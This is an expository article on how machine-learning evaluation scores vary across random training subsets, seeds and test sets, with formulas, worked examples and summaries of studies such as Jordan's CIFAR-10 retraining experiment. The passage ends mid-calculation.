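# Variance of model evaluation scores across random training subsets: how it shrinks with subset size and how to report it

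## What varies when a model is trained again on a different random subset?

Training a model again on a different random subset of the same examples produces a slightly different model and, usually, a different evaluation score. The variance of evaluation scores across random training subsets measures how much the score changes. It matters whenever a researcher trains a model once and reports the result as a property of the method, because another subset would have given a different score. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark score as one realization of a random variable.

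The *training pool* is the collection of N examples available for training. A *training subset* is a random selection of n of them, and n is the *subset size*. The *test set* is a separate collection of examples not used for training. The *score* is the trained model's numerical result on the evaluation, such as the percentage of test questions it gets right.

Training also involves random choices unrelated to which examples are in the subset. A neural network starts from random weights and usually takes its examples in random order, and a single number, the *seed*, fixes those choices. The seed can also fix other choices, depending on the kind of training. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an experiment on agents that learn by acting on a series of maps, the seed sets the initial weights, the order of the maps and the random stream from which the agent samples its actions. A *run* is one complete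 training on one subset with one seed, followed by one evaluation, and R is the number of runs at a given subset size. Two runs with the same subset and seed can still give different results. According to the University of Edinburgh's course notes *Error bars*, rounding on parallel hardware can differ between otherwise identical runs, sometimes by enough to matter as much as new initial weights.

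### A running example from 2015

Kaltenbacher, Kirk and Lee (2015), in *A Preliminary Study on the Learning Informativeness of Data Subsets*, used a simple design to study how much training text a system could do without. A random 5 million lines gave an accuracy of 64.14% on one of their measures, against 75.14% for the whole corpus, so a small sample kept most of the quality. That raised the question of how much the result depended on which lines they drew.

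Kaltenbacher and colleagues drew their random subsets from the UMBC WebBase corpus, about 17 GB of English text. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) built the corpus from a February 2007 crawl of 100 million web pages, dropping duplicates, non-English text and paragraphs shorter than 200 characters, which left roughly three billion words. Kaltenbacher and colleagues drew 100 subsets at each of three sizes, 1 million, 5 million and 10 million lines. They estimate that 5 million lines is about 4% of the corpus, which implies a pool of roughly N = 125 million lines.

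Each subset was scored in two ways. The first used word2vec, a method from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) that learns a list of numbers (a vector) for each word from the words that occur near it. The usual test is a set of analogy questions. To find the word that relates to *small* as *biggest* relates to *big*, one computes vector(biggest) − vector(big) + vector(small) and looks up the word with the nearest vector. Only an exact match with *smallest* counts as correct, so a synonym is marked wrong.

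The second score was the perplexity of an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it by counting word sequences in the training text. (The n is the length of the sequence, not the subset size.) Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call perplexity the standard measure of a language model's quality apart from any application. For a test text of W words, perplexity is the Wth root of the inverse of the probability that the model assigns to the text, so lower is better. A model that gave every word in the test text a probability of 1/100 would have a perplexity of 100.

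The design yields six groups of 100 scores, which Kaltenbacher and colleagues used to test whether the scores follow a normal distribution and whether their variance falls as the subsets grow. They do not state which seeds or test items they used. The seeds probably matter little for perplexity, since plain counting involves no random choice. But word2vec training does involve random choices. For example, one of the two versions that Mikolov and colleagues describe randomly chooses how many neighbouring words to use at each position. The spread of the word2vec accuracies may therefore reflect both the lines and the seed, and one score per subset is not enough to separate the two effects.

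Researchers still use this design, though both kinds of model are now outdated. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to small neural networks that predict a number and its uncertainty. For each of six datasets, they set aside 30% of the data as a fixed test set, then drew 50 training subsets at each of nine sizes from 10 to 2,000 examples. Their runs differed in initial weights as well as training examples, so the variance they report includes both effects.

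### Standard deviation and standard error

Suppose R runs at one subset size give the scores S₁, …, S_R, with mean S̄. The sample variance is the average squared distance from that mean, with one small correction:

s² = [(S₁ − S̄)² + … + (S_R − S̄)²] / (R − 1)

Dividing by R − 1 instead of R corrects for scores lying a little closer to their own sample mean than to the true one. Variance is in squared units, so people usually report its square root, the *standard deviation* s, which has the same units as the score. For the 5-million-line subsets of 2015, the variance of word2vec accuracy was about 1.04, so the standard deviation was 1.02 percentage points, meaning that a typical run scored about one point above or below the group's average.

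The *standard error* measures the uncertainty in the average. If the R runs are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance Rσ². The mean is the sum divided by R, so its variance is Rσ²/R² = σ²/R. The standard error is the square root of this, estimated as s/√R, which is 0.10 points for 100 runs. If Kaltenbacher and colleagues had drawn 400 subsets, the standard error would have dropped to about 0.05, but the standard deviation would have stayed near 1.02, because extra runs don't change how much individual runs vary.

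So the accuracy of one model trained on a random 5-million-line subset can be expected to differ from the average by about a point, while the average itself is already known to within about a tenth of a point. Papers report both figures after a "±" sign, even though one is ten times the other. The University of Edinburgh notes say that authors are sometimes unclear about which one they mean, and recommend the standard deviation for showing how much a future fit is likely to vary.

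The smaller number applies only to the mean over all possible 5-million-line subsets of this corpus. A crawl from another year would have its own mean, and drawing more subsets from the 2007 pages would not help estimate it.

### Dividing the variance between subset and seed

When a score depends on both a random subset D and a random seed, a standard identity, the law of total variance, divides its variance into two parts. Keep the test set fixed and write E for an average and Var for a variance:

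Var(S) = Var(E[S | D]) + E(Var[S | D])

E[S | D] is the average score over all seeds for one subset. The variance of these averages across subsets is the *subset variance*, the first term. Var[S | D] is the variance of the score across seeds for a fixed subset, and its average over subsets is the *seed variance*.

To prove the law, let μ be the overall mean and write a score's deviation from it as S − μ = (S − E[S | D]) + (E[S | D] − μ). Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term. Within any one subset, the first bracket averages to zero over seeds and the second is constant, so the cross term averages to zero. The averages of the two squares are the two terms of the law.

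An invented example with three equally likely subsets and two equally likely seeds shows the arithmetic:

| Subset | Score with seed 1 | Score with seed 2 | Mean over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 64 | 63 |
| B | 65 | 67 | 66 |
| C | 59 | 61 | 60 |

The overall mean is 63. The subset means deviate from it by 0, 3 and −3, so the subset variance is (0 + 9 + 9)/3 = 6. Within each subset the scores lie one point either side of their mean, so the seed variance is 1. Computed directly from the six scores, the variance is 42/6 = 7, as the law requires. (These six outcomes are the entire distribution and not a sample from it, so the divisor is 6.)

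The division has a practical consequence, which Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, worked out for a neighbouring problem. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of certain data from a trained model. Researchers commonly train one model, run the unlearning procedure on it several times with different seeds, and average. Lanyon and colleagues showed that repeats at the inner level cannot generally stand in for repeats at the outer one. Carried over to subsets and seeds, their formula for the variance of an average over I subsets, with J fresh seeds on each, is

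Var(average) = (subset variance + seed variance / J) / I

With the variances in the table, the average score over 100 seeds on a single subset has a variance of 6.01. The average over ten subsets with one seed each has a variance of 0.7 and takes a tenth as many training runs. Adding seeds reduces only the seed variance, so if the subset variance is large, the average becomes a precise estimate of a score specific to one subset.

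The two terms add up exactly because of how the law of total variance defines them, but spreads measured in other ways need not. A common shortcut is to vary one source of randomness at a time while holding the others at arbitrary fixed values. Bouthillier and colleagues measured several sources this way and warned that the total variance is not simply the sum of the pieces. *The FID Lottery* (2026) examines a widely used score for image generators. Combining its spreads from three separately varied sources of training randomness (by taking the square root of the sum of their squares) predicted a standard deviation of about 0.50, but varying everything at once gave 0.44. The sources interact. A seed that helps on one subset may hurt on another, and one-at-a-time measurements can count that joint effect once for each source involved. The law of total variance counts it only once, as part of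 the seed variance.

### Noise from the test set

So far the test set has stayed fixed, but it too is a finite sample, and a model's score on it differs from the score the same model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. For accuracy the size of this *test-set noise* is easy to work out. Suppose a trained model gets each question right with probability p. One question then contributes a 1 or a 0, with variance p(1 − p). Averaging over m independent questions divides the variance by m, so the standard error is

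√(p(1 − p)/m)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies this to HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At 50% accuracy, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.25/164) = 0.039, or about 4 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many problems.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but those in the word2vec test set are far from independent. Mikolov and colleagues published 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions. If the 2015 study used all of them, the formula gives a standard error of 0.34 points at 64.14% accuracy. But the questions were made by combining pairs from a short list of word pairs. *SubGram* (2018) counted 313 distinct pairs behind the 10,675 syntactic questions, so one poor vector, such as the one for *rapidly*, can cause wrong answers to dozens of questions. The true standard error is probably well above 0.34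 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much this can matter for language models. One of its examples is MGSM, a mathematics test whose 2,500 questions are 250 questions translated into several languages. Treating all 2,500 as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while allowing for the groups gave 1.62.

Even a correct error bar of this kind does not measure how much the score would vary if the model were retrained. Its formula uses only p and m, which describe one finished model and one test set, so it does not account for the training subset or the seed. Suppose the six scores in the table above are true accuracies, in per cent, and someone tests one of the six models on a million independent questions. The error bar is then about 0.05 points, but the standard deviation between runs is √7, or about 2.6 points, which is more than fifty times as large.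 A bigger test set would shrink the error bar further without changing the standard deviation between runs.

In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) argue that which variance matters depends on whether one is evaluating trained models or a learning algorithm. For a company choosing between two finished models for its product, the main statistical worry is test-set noise. A research paper usually makes a claim about a learning algorithm's expected performance over training sets, random states and test data. For this case, Eve and colleagues apply the law of total variance again, this time conditioning on the trained model. This splits the variance into the average test-set noise and the variance of the models' true performance from one training to the next. An error bar computed from test items estimates only the test-set noise.

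The same split appears even when no network is retrained. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied methods that improve an AI agent by rewriting its prompts and other supporting material while its weights stay frozen (*The Resolution Hypothesis*). Only evaluation noise limits how precisely one finished prompt can be judged. A comparison of two methods must also account for variation between independent runs of each, since every run produces a different prompt.

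Retraining a model many times and scoring it on the same test set also cannot show how the score would have changed with other questions. Wang makes this point about experiments that change the seed and rerun the same questions, and calls the missing variation "data noise", where "data" means the test questions, not the training data. If the analogy questions of 2015 happened to be fairly easy, all 100 accuracies at a given size would have been too high, and the variance among them would barely have reflected this.

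## How is the spread of scores measured, and how many runs does that take?

To measure how the spread of scores depends on subset size, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Set aside a test set and never change it. The other N examples form the training pool.
2. Choose the subset sizes. Sizes that grow by a constant factor, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800, make it easy to see what happens each time n doubles.
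3. At each size, draw R random subsets from the pool, each independently of the others.
4. Train one model on every subset, with a fresh seed each time.
5. Score every model on the test set.
6. At each size, compute the sample variance s² of the R scores.

Measuring the spread takes R trainings per size. Kaltenbacher and colleagues drew 300 subsets in all. *Sample size determination via learning-type curves* (2023) describes a similar procedure with 50 sizes and 100 draws at each, or 5,000 trainings. In *Generalization performance distributions along learning curves*, Turan, Loog and Tax (2026) used ten datasets and trained 1,000 times at every size from a single example up to 70% of the data. This was feasible because their models were small, such as logistic regression and decision trees.

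Steps 1, 3 and 4 all allow alternatives, and the choice affects what the variance in step 6 measures.

### Drawing the subsets

Turan and colleagues compared three ways of drawing subsets. *Random* sampling draws each subset without replacement, so no example appears in it twice. All the examples return to the pool before the next draw, so different subsets can overlap. If each subset has n of the pool's N examples, an example in one subset has a chance n/N of being in another, and two subsets share n²/N examples on average. For the 5-million-line subsets of 2015, that is about 200,000 lines, or 4% of each subset. When n is 70% of the pool, two subsets share 70% of their examples on average. Models trained on such similar subsets score more alike than models trained on entirely new data would, and the finite-pool factor 1 − n/N describes this reduction in spread.

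*Bootstrap* sampling works with replacement, so the same example can be picked several times. The chance that n picks from a pool of N examples all miss a given example is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, or about e^(−n/N). When n = N this is 0.37, so a bootstrap sample as large as the pool contains only about 63% of the pool's examples. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, therefore treat 1 − 1/e, or 63%, as the bootstrap's training fraction. With 5 million picks from 125 million lines, the same formula implies that about 98% of the picks would be distinct, so the choice between sampling with and without replacement would hardly have mattered in 2015.

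Whether examples are drawn with or without replacement matters a great deal when the subset is nearly as large as the pool. Without replacement, a subset as large as the pool (n = N) is the same every time, so the subset variance is zero. Bouthillier and colleagues had one finite dataset per task and wanted to imitate drawing new datasets of the same size, so they used the bootstrap, which samples with replacement. However, 1,000 bootstrap draws from a pool of 1,000 contain only about 632 different examples, so the scores are closer to those of a smaller training set.

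*Additive* sampling shuffles the pool and takes the first 100 examples, then the first 200, and so on, with a new shuffle for each series. At any one size, each subset is still an ordinary random subset, so the expected variance is the same as under random sampling. But an unusual batch of 100 examples stays in every larger subset of its series, so estimation errors at neighbouring sizes tend to go in the same direction. This makes the curve look smoother than its precision warrants. If a researcher fits a line to it as though the estimates at different sizes were independent, the error bars on the slope can be too narrow.

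Turan and colleagues closely examined one classifier and dataset and found no substantial difference between the three schemes. Fixing the test set had a more visible effect, shifting the peaks in the distribution of scores and adding new ones.

### Fixed and changing test sets

Instead of using a fixed test set, one can test each model on the examples left out of its training subset. The spread of scores then includes test-set noise, which depends on the training subset size n. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples and a model has 80% accuracy. Training on 100 examples leaves 900 for testing, and the standard error is 1.3 percentage points by the formula √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the accuracy and m is the number of test examples. Training on 700 leaves 300, and the standard error rises to 2.3 points. The measured spread could therefore grow with n even as the models became more alike.

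The procedure in *Sample size determination via learning-type curves* has the opposite problem. It splits each subsample 70/30 into training and test examples, so the test set grows with the subsample. A subsample of 100 has 30 test examples and one of 1,000 has 300, which at 80% accuracy reduces the standard error from 7.3 points to 2.3. The variance from testing would therefore be inversely proportional to subset size even if the choice of training examples made no difference. This does no harm when the aim is to plan how much data a study should collect, since a larger study also has more test data, but it makes the procedure a poor way to measure how training subsets affect scores.

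*Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (2012) shows that noise from a small test set can hide how well a model performs. It compares the same models' results on a large test set and on the examples held out by cross-validation, which repeatedly splits a dataset into training and test parts and averages the scores. At most 25 examples were held out, and test-set noise dominated the cross-validation results. Models trained on 4 to 10 samples happened to recognize one class, white blood cells, exceptionally well, but the cross-validation curve had two dips in that range.

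Bouthillier and colleagues nevertheless recommend redrawing the test examples, with good reason, because they want to estimate a method's expected performance on the whole population rather than on one test set. The "data" variance they report therefore covers the draw of both training and test examples, and cannot be read as subset variance.

Redrawn splits of one dataset also share examples, which makes their scores correlated. Let σ² be the variance of one score and τ the covariance between scores from two splits. Eve and colleagues give a formula, due to Nadeau and Bengio, for the variance of an average over R splits:

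Var(average) = σ²/R + τ(R − 1)/R

Adding splits never reduces the variance of the mean score below τ. The sample variance s² is also too low on average. It equals half the squared difference between two scores, averaged over all pairs, and its expected value is σ² − τ when scores are correlated. The shared examples contribute equally to every score, so their contribution cancels when scores are subtracted. Nadeau and Bengio suggested that τ/σ² is roughly the fraction of the data used for testing, so with a 20% test fraction, s² would be about a fifth too low. This approximation is rough, and Eve and colleagues found experimentally that extra splits helped for longer than it implies.

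O'Connell and Speiser similarly divide the variance of a cross-validated average into *sampling variance*, which comes from the particular data a researcher has, and *split noise*, which comes from the random splitting. Repeating the random splits reduces only the split noise. They also show theoretically that K-fold cross-validation removes most of the split noise without extra repeats, because it tests on each example equally often and so has no split noise to a first approximation.

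### Separating subset variance from seed variance

One run per subset, as in step 4 above, leaves the two variances mixed together. To separate them, a researcher trains on each of K subsets with J different seeds. Write the score of seed j on subset i as

Sᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall mean, aᵢ is the effect of the subset, with variance V, and eᵢⱼ is the effect of the seed, with variance W. The variance of scores within one subset estimates W directly. The mean score of a subset contains aᵢ plus an average of J seed effects, so the means vary with variance V + W/J. They overstate the subset variance by W/J, which gives the estimators

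W = average of the K within-subset sample variances

V = sample variance of the K subset means − W/J

Here is an invented example with K = 4 and J = 3, using new seeds for every subset:

| Subset | Three scores | Mean | Variance within subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61, 59, 63 | 61 | 4 |
| 2 | 64, 65, 63 | 64 | 1 |
| 3 | 63, 66, 63 | 64 | 3 |
| 4 | 69, 65, 67 | 67 | 4 |

The seed variance is (4 + 1 + 3 + 4)/4 = 3. The subset means deviate from 64 by −3, 0, 0 and 3, so their sample variance is 18/3 = 6. The subset variance is 6 − 3/3 = 5, and a single run on a new subset with a new seed has an estimated variance of 5 + 3 = 8. Treating the twelve scores as independent runs would give 78/11, or about 7.1, which is too low because scores from the same subset resemble one another.

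The subtraction can produce a negative estimate, even though a variance cannot be negative. If the four means had been 63, 64, 64 and 65, their variance would have been 0.67 and the estimate 0.67 − 1 = −0.33. A negative estimate is best read as a sign that the seeds alone could account for the differences between subsets. Wang makes the same kind of correction for language models that answer each test question several times, so that the result no longer depends on how many answers were sampled.

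When every subset uses the same J seeds, subtracting W/J removes too much, because a seed that raises scores equally on every subset adds nothing to the variance among the subset means. *Memory or a Clock?* uses this crossed design, with 30 seeds and a shared set of maps. Its statistical model has separate variances for seeds, for maps, for seeds that do unusually well on particular maps, and for repeated evaluations of the same weights on the same map. With subsets in place of maps, one would subtract only the last two of these variances, divided by J.

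Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, describe the linear mixed-effects model, the general tool for such problems. It estimates all the variances together, allows for interactions, and handles missing runs, such as those from crashed training jobs. They also compute a reliability coefficient, the share of the total variance that comes from the objects of interest, which in their case are test sentences. If the objects are subsets, the coefficient from the table is 5/(5 + 3) = 0.63, which is also the estimated correlation between two models trained on the same subset with different seeds.

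### Pecher and colleagues' algorithm

Real training has more than two random factors. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, studied text classification with 1,000 labelled examples and examined up to five: which examples have labels, how the data divide into training and test sets, the order of the examples, the initial weights, and which examples go into a prompt. The last of these matters for *in-context learning*, where a language model sees a few solved examples in its prompt and its weights do not change. Their algorithm measures one factor at a time while allowing for its interactions with the rest:

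1. Pick the factor to investigate, such as the order of the examples.
2. Choose a random setting of all the other factors and hold it fixed.
3. Train and score N times, changing only the investigated factor. Record the mean and standard deviation of the N scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new settings of the other factors, M times in all. The scores fill a table of M rows and N columns.
5. Average the M standard deviations. This is the *contributed* standard deviation of the factor.
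6. Take the standard deviation of the M row means. This is the *mitigated* standard deviation, the joint effect of everything else.
7. Run another L = N × M trainings in which every factor varies at random. Their standard deviation is the overall spread.
8. Compute the importance score: (contributed − mitigated)/overall. A factor counts as important if the score is above zero.

Here N is the number of runs in a row, not the size of the training pool. Pecher and colleagues used N = 10 throughout. They set M = 100 for small models that they trained further and M = 20 for in-context learning, where each run takes more compute.

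Their results for Flan-T5, a small language model, on judging the sentiment of sentences show why step 4 is needed. The overall standard deviation was 2.24 points. When they held the other factors at one arbitrary setting, changing the order of the examples gave a standard deviation of 3.01, which is larger than the overall figure. Averaged over many settings, it was only 0.87. By the law of total variance, the *average* variance within a setting cannot exceed the total, but the variance within a single setting can. The mitigated standard deviation was 1.93, so the importance of order was (0.87 − 1.93)/2.24 = −0.47. A single setting can also understate a factor's effect. For a larger model, Zephyr-7B, the choice of prompt examples gave a standard deviation of 0.41 at one setting and 0.74 on average, compared with 1.04 overall.

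The algorithm omits the subtraction from the previous section, so its row means still include some variance from the investigated factor, roughly the contributed variance divided by N. For the choice of prompt examples in Flan-T5, the contributed standard deviation was 2.12 and the mitigated standard deviation was 0.84. Subtracting 2.12²/10 from 0.84² lowers the mitigated standard deviation to about 0.51 and raises the importance score from 0.57 to 0.72. The conclusion is the same here, but it could change for a factor whose score is near zero. The score is also not a share of the variance, because it is a difference of standard deviations, which do not add up the way variances do.

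Pecher and colleagues tested how far they could reduce the computation, and found that using fewer test examples distorted the scores more than using fewer runs. Increasing the number of settings from 100 to 500 changed little. Ten settings with 1,000 test examples, about 1% of the original computation, still identified the same factors as important. With ten settings and only 500 test examples, the importance of the choice of labelled examples fell from 0.56 to zero, because the mitigated standard deviation rose from 0.90 to 2.19.

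### How precise is an estimated standard deviation?

A standard deviation from a handful of runs is itself very uncertain. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with true variance σ², the quantity (R − 1)s²/σ² follows a *chi-square distribution* with R − 1 degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of R − 1 squared standard normal variables. For R = 5, that sum lies between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95% of cases. Solving for σ gives an interval from s√(4/11.14) = 0.60s to s√(4/0.484) = 2.87s. The same calculation for other numbers of runs gives:

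| Runs R | Lower limit of 95% interval | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 s | 6.28 s |
| 5 | 0.60 s | 2.87 s |
| 10 | 0.69 s | 1.83 s |
| 25 | 0.78 s | 1.39 s |
| 50 | 0.84 s | 1.25 s |
| 100 | 0.88 s | 1.16 s |
| 1,000 | 0.96 s | 1.05 s |

For larger R, the relative standard error of s is about 1/√(2(R − 1)), which is 10% at 50 runs and 5% at 200. Kaltenbacher and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.02 points from 100 runs at 5 million lines, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.18.

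Experiments on language models rarely have that many runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the spread of the loss across five runs per condition for models with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. The confidence interval for the first figure is 0.0049 to 0.024, which includes the other two, so five runs per condition are too few to rank the three.

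With three runs per condition, even a fivefold difference in standard deviation may be due to chance. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) varied the random selection of training documents at a fixed training seed and, separately, the training seed at a fixed selection. For one model with 3.3 billion parameters, the standard deviation was 0.45 percentage points across document selections and 0.09 across training seeds. If the true variances were equal, one sample variance would still be at least 25 times the other about 8% of the time with three runs each.

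The chi-square intervals also depend on normality, and heavy tails make them too narrow. If κ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for the normal distribution, the relative standard error of s is about ½√(2/(R − 1) + κ/R). With 50 runs and κ = 3, it is 16%, compared with 10% for a normal distribution. One remedy is to resample the runs with replacement, recompute the spread each time, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Memory or a Clock?* computes its intervals this way, using 1,000 resamples of its seeds.

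A small number of runs can also miss part of the distribution. Turan and colleagues show a small neural network whose accuracies form two separate clusters, one of them below 50%. If a low-accuracy cluster like this held 5% of runs, five runs would miss it 77% of the time, 25 runs 28% of the time, and 50 runs 8% of the time. Earlier collections of such measurements typically used 25 repetitions per size, which Turan and colleagues judged too few for studying whole distributions.

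When the aim is to separate subset variance from seed variance, the number of subsets matters as well as the total number of runs. In the invented table, the variance of 6 among the subset means rests on just four subsets, and its 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 83. For normal effects, the squared standard error of the estimated subset variance is

2(V + W/J)²/(K − 1) + 2W²/(J²K(J − 1))

Suppose V = 5 and W = 3, as in the table, and there is money for 100 runs. Fifty subsets with two seeds each give a standard error of 1.3, while ten subsets with ten seeds each give 2.5. If the seeds matter much more, say V = 1 and W = 10, the ranking reverses, with standard errors of 1.6 and 0.95. (How many runs it takes to compare two methods is a separate question, which depends on the size of the difference between them.)

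### Seeds that do not change everything

Adding runs does not help measure a source of variation that stays the same in all of them. Sometimes a source is held fixed deliberately. One experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (2025), on models with 1.3 billion parameters, kept the data order fixed and changed only the initial weights, and benchmark accuracies still varied substantially. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines separate measures for the two sources, "seed noise" for initialization and "data order noise" for the order of the documents. It also averages each model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training) before taking the standard deviation. Averaging smooths out fluctuations late in training, so this spread is likely to be smaller than the spread of scores from single final checkpoints.

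In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, Liu and Wu (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images, using seeds 1, 2 and 3, and reported the mean and standard deviation of its scores. The seed controlled the initial weights and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Because of a configuration error, the seed did not reach the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs went through the 665,000 training examples in the same order. The "±" in their tables therefore leaves out variance from data order, and it also leaves out subset variance because every run used the complete dataset. Liu and Wu disclose the error in an appendix and give a one-line fix.

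They describe the reported spread as a lower bound on the full seed variance and expect it to widen modestly once the order varies too. It probably will, but it may not, because the spread at one fixed setting can happen to be larger than the overall spread, as with Flan-T5. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, the standard deviation was 0.47 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.25 to 3. The shuffling error is easy to catch in advance by logging which examples are in the first few batches under each seed and checking whether the order changes.

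## How much of the spread comes from the training data rather than the seed or the test set?

A 2021 study by Bouthillier and colleagues suggested that the training data was the main source of the spread. They varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, on five tasks: recognizing objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10), outlining objects in larger ones, judging the sentiment of a sentence, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting whether a protein fragment binds to an immune-system molecule. Resampling the data gave the largest variance. Changing the initial weights usually gave less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the examples. They also repeated the automated search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, 20 times with each of three search methods, and this added about as much variance on average as the initial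 weights.

But each resampling also redrew the test examples, which stayed the same when only the initial weights varied. On the three classification tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues found that the spread under resampling roughly matched the binomial formula for test-set noise, √(p(1 − p)/m). They concluded that the limited size of the test set explains most of what they had measured as the effect of the data.

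Even when the observed standard deviation roughly matches the formula, the choice of training subset may still contribute some variance, because variances add, not standard deviations. Suppose the formula gives a test-set standard deviation of 1.0 point and the observed standard deviation is 1.1. The remaining standard deviation is √(1.21 − 1.00), or 0.46 points, which is almost half the test-set noise even though the observed value is only 10% higher than the formula's.

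### Lucky seeds on a finite test set

A finite test set also inflates the spread when every run is scored on the same images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. After 64 passes through the training images, accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan estimated that accuracy on unlimited similar images would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

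Two equally good networks can score differently because they get different images wrong. These differences would cancel out over an endless supply of images, but on 10,000 images one network can score higher by chance. Jordan checked this by splitting the test set into two halves. If some seeds produced better networks, the runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other, but the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

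The estimate of 0.033 comes from looking at the test images one by one. Let eᵢ be 1 if a trained network gets test example i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The error rate on m test examples is the average of the eᵢ, so its variance across runs is

Var(test score) = (1/m²) × [sum of Var(eᵢ) over all examples + sum of Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j]

If a share εᵢ of the runs get example i wrong, then Var(eᵢ) = εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). The first sum therefore gives the variance that would arise if every error were an independent coin flip, with a different coin for each image. The covariances reflect real differences between networks, because a better network makes fewer errors on images in general, so its errors rise and fall together. For two test examples drawn independently, the covariance is on average exactly the variance of the true error rate. There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which gives the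 estimator

Var(true score) ≈ m/(m − 1) × [Var(test score) − (1/m²) × sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

For CIFAR-10, independent errors would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The difference between their squares is 0.0012. Its square root, 0.034, agrees with Jordan's 0.033 apart from rounding. About 95% of the variance between runs came from the finite test set.

Estimating the difference between two nearly equal numbers takes many runs. With 50 runs instead of 60,000, the standard error of the observed variance would be about 20%, or 0.0045 squared points, which is four times the difference being estimated.

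Jordan's result holds for stable, fully trained networks tested on the kind of data they were trained on. After only four passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points on the test set and the estimated true standard deviation was 0.52, so the networks differed in quality. BERT-Large, a language model that Jordan fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases, also differed in quality between runs, with a test-set standard deviation of 2.24 points and an estimated true one of 2.08. For the smaller BERT-Base, the two values were 0.80 and 0.21. Classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs had a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

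More recent work has found other cases where retraining changes the score more than the limited size of the evaluation does. In *The FID Lottery*, which scored 25 image generators ten times each, retraining gave a standard deviation of 0.438, while generating new images from the same network gave 0.137. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a language model again with a new seed moved its score by about twice the usual error bar for the test questions. Independent errors cannot explain a spread that large, because the average of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) is never more than p(1 − p), so on a fixed test set they produce at most the binomial variance. At least half of the variance between those runs must come from errors that occur together, either because some of the models were better or because some of the questions were closely related.

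### What this means for the 2021 ranking

Jordan's analysis also suggests why Bouthillier and colleagues found about half as much variance from the initial weights as from the data. Consider a task with two classes, and suppose that the trained networks are *calibrated* as a group, meaning that of the examples that 30% of networks label positive, 30% really are positive. Now take an example that a share q of networks labels positive. With probability q it is positive, and a share 1 − q of the networks get it wrong. With probability 1 − q it is negative, and a share q get it wrong. The expected error rate is 2q(1 − q). The variance of the error across networks is q(1 − q) in both cases, which is half the expected error rate. With independent errors, the variance of the score on a fixed test set is therefore

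error rate / (2m)

Jordan tested this formula on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and it predicted the observed spread almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

If the test examples are redrawn for every run, the variance is instead the binomial variance, error rate × (1 − error rate)/m. At an error rate of 5%, changing the seed on a fixed test set produces 0.5/0.95, or 53%, of that variance, and the share is larger at higher error rates. The share is similar for the ten-class version of CIFAR-10. At Jordan's average accuracy of 94.42%, the binomial standard deviation is 0.23 points and the standard deviation across seeds is 0.149 points, so the share is 0.149²/0.23², or about 42%.

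Varying the data could have produced about twice as much variance as varying the initial weights even if the choice of training examples had no effect. The subset variance may still have been large, but the ranking of data above initial weights is only weak evidence of that.

Jordan's experiment doesn't show how much of the spread comes from the training data either, because every run used the same data. The 0.033 points reflect only the effect of the seed. But the estimator would work just as well if each run used a different random subset. It would then estimate the combined variance of the true score due to the subset and the seed, excluding the variance due to the finite test set.

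### Why the effects do not add up

Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so experiments usually have few runs and vary only the seed. In the five-run comparison from *Pre-training under infinite compute*, every model trained on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied. If the two sources acted separately, their variances would add, giving a combined standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or 0.0105.

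To see what is going on, divide the total variance into a part a that depends only on the initial weights, a part b that depends only on the order, and a part c that depends on the combination of the two. Varying the weights at a fixed order gives a + c on average. Varying the order with fixed weights gives b + c. Varying both gives a + b + c, so adding the two separate measurements counts c twice. In units of 0.00001, the measurements are

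a + c = 5.8

b + c = 5.2

a + b + c = 6.7

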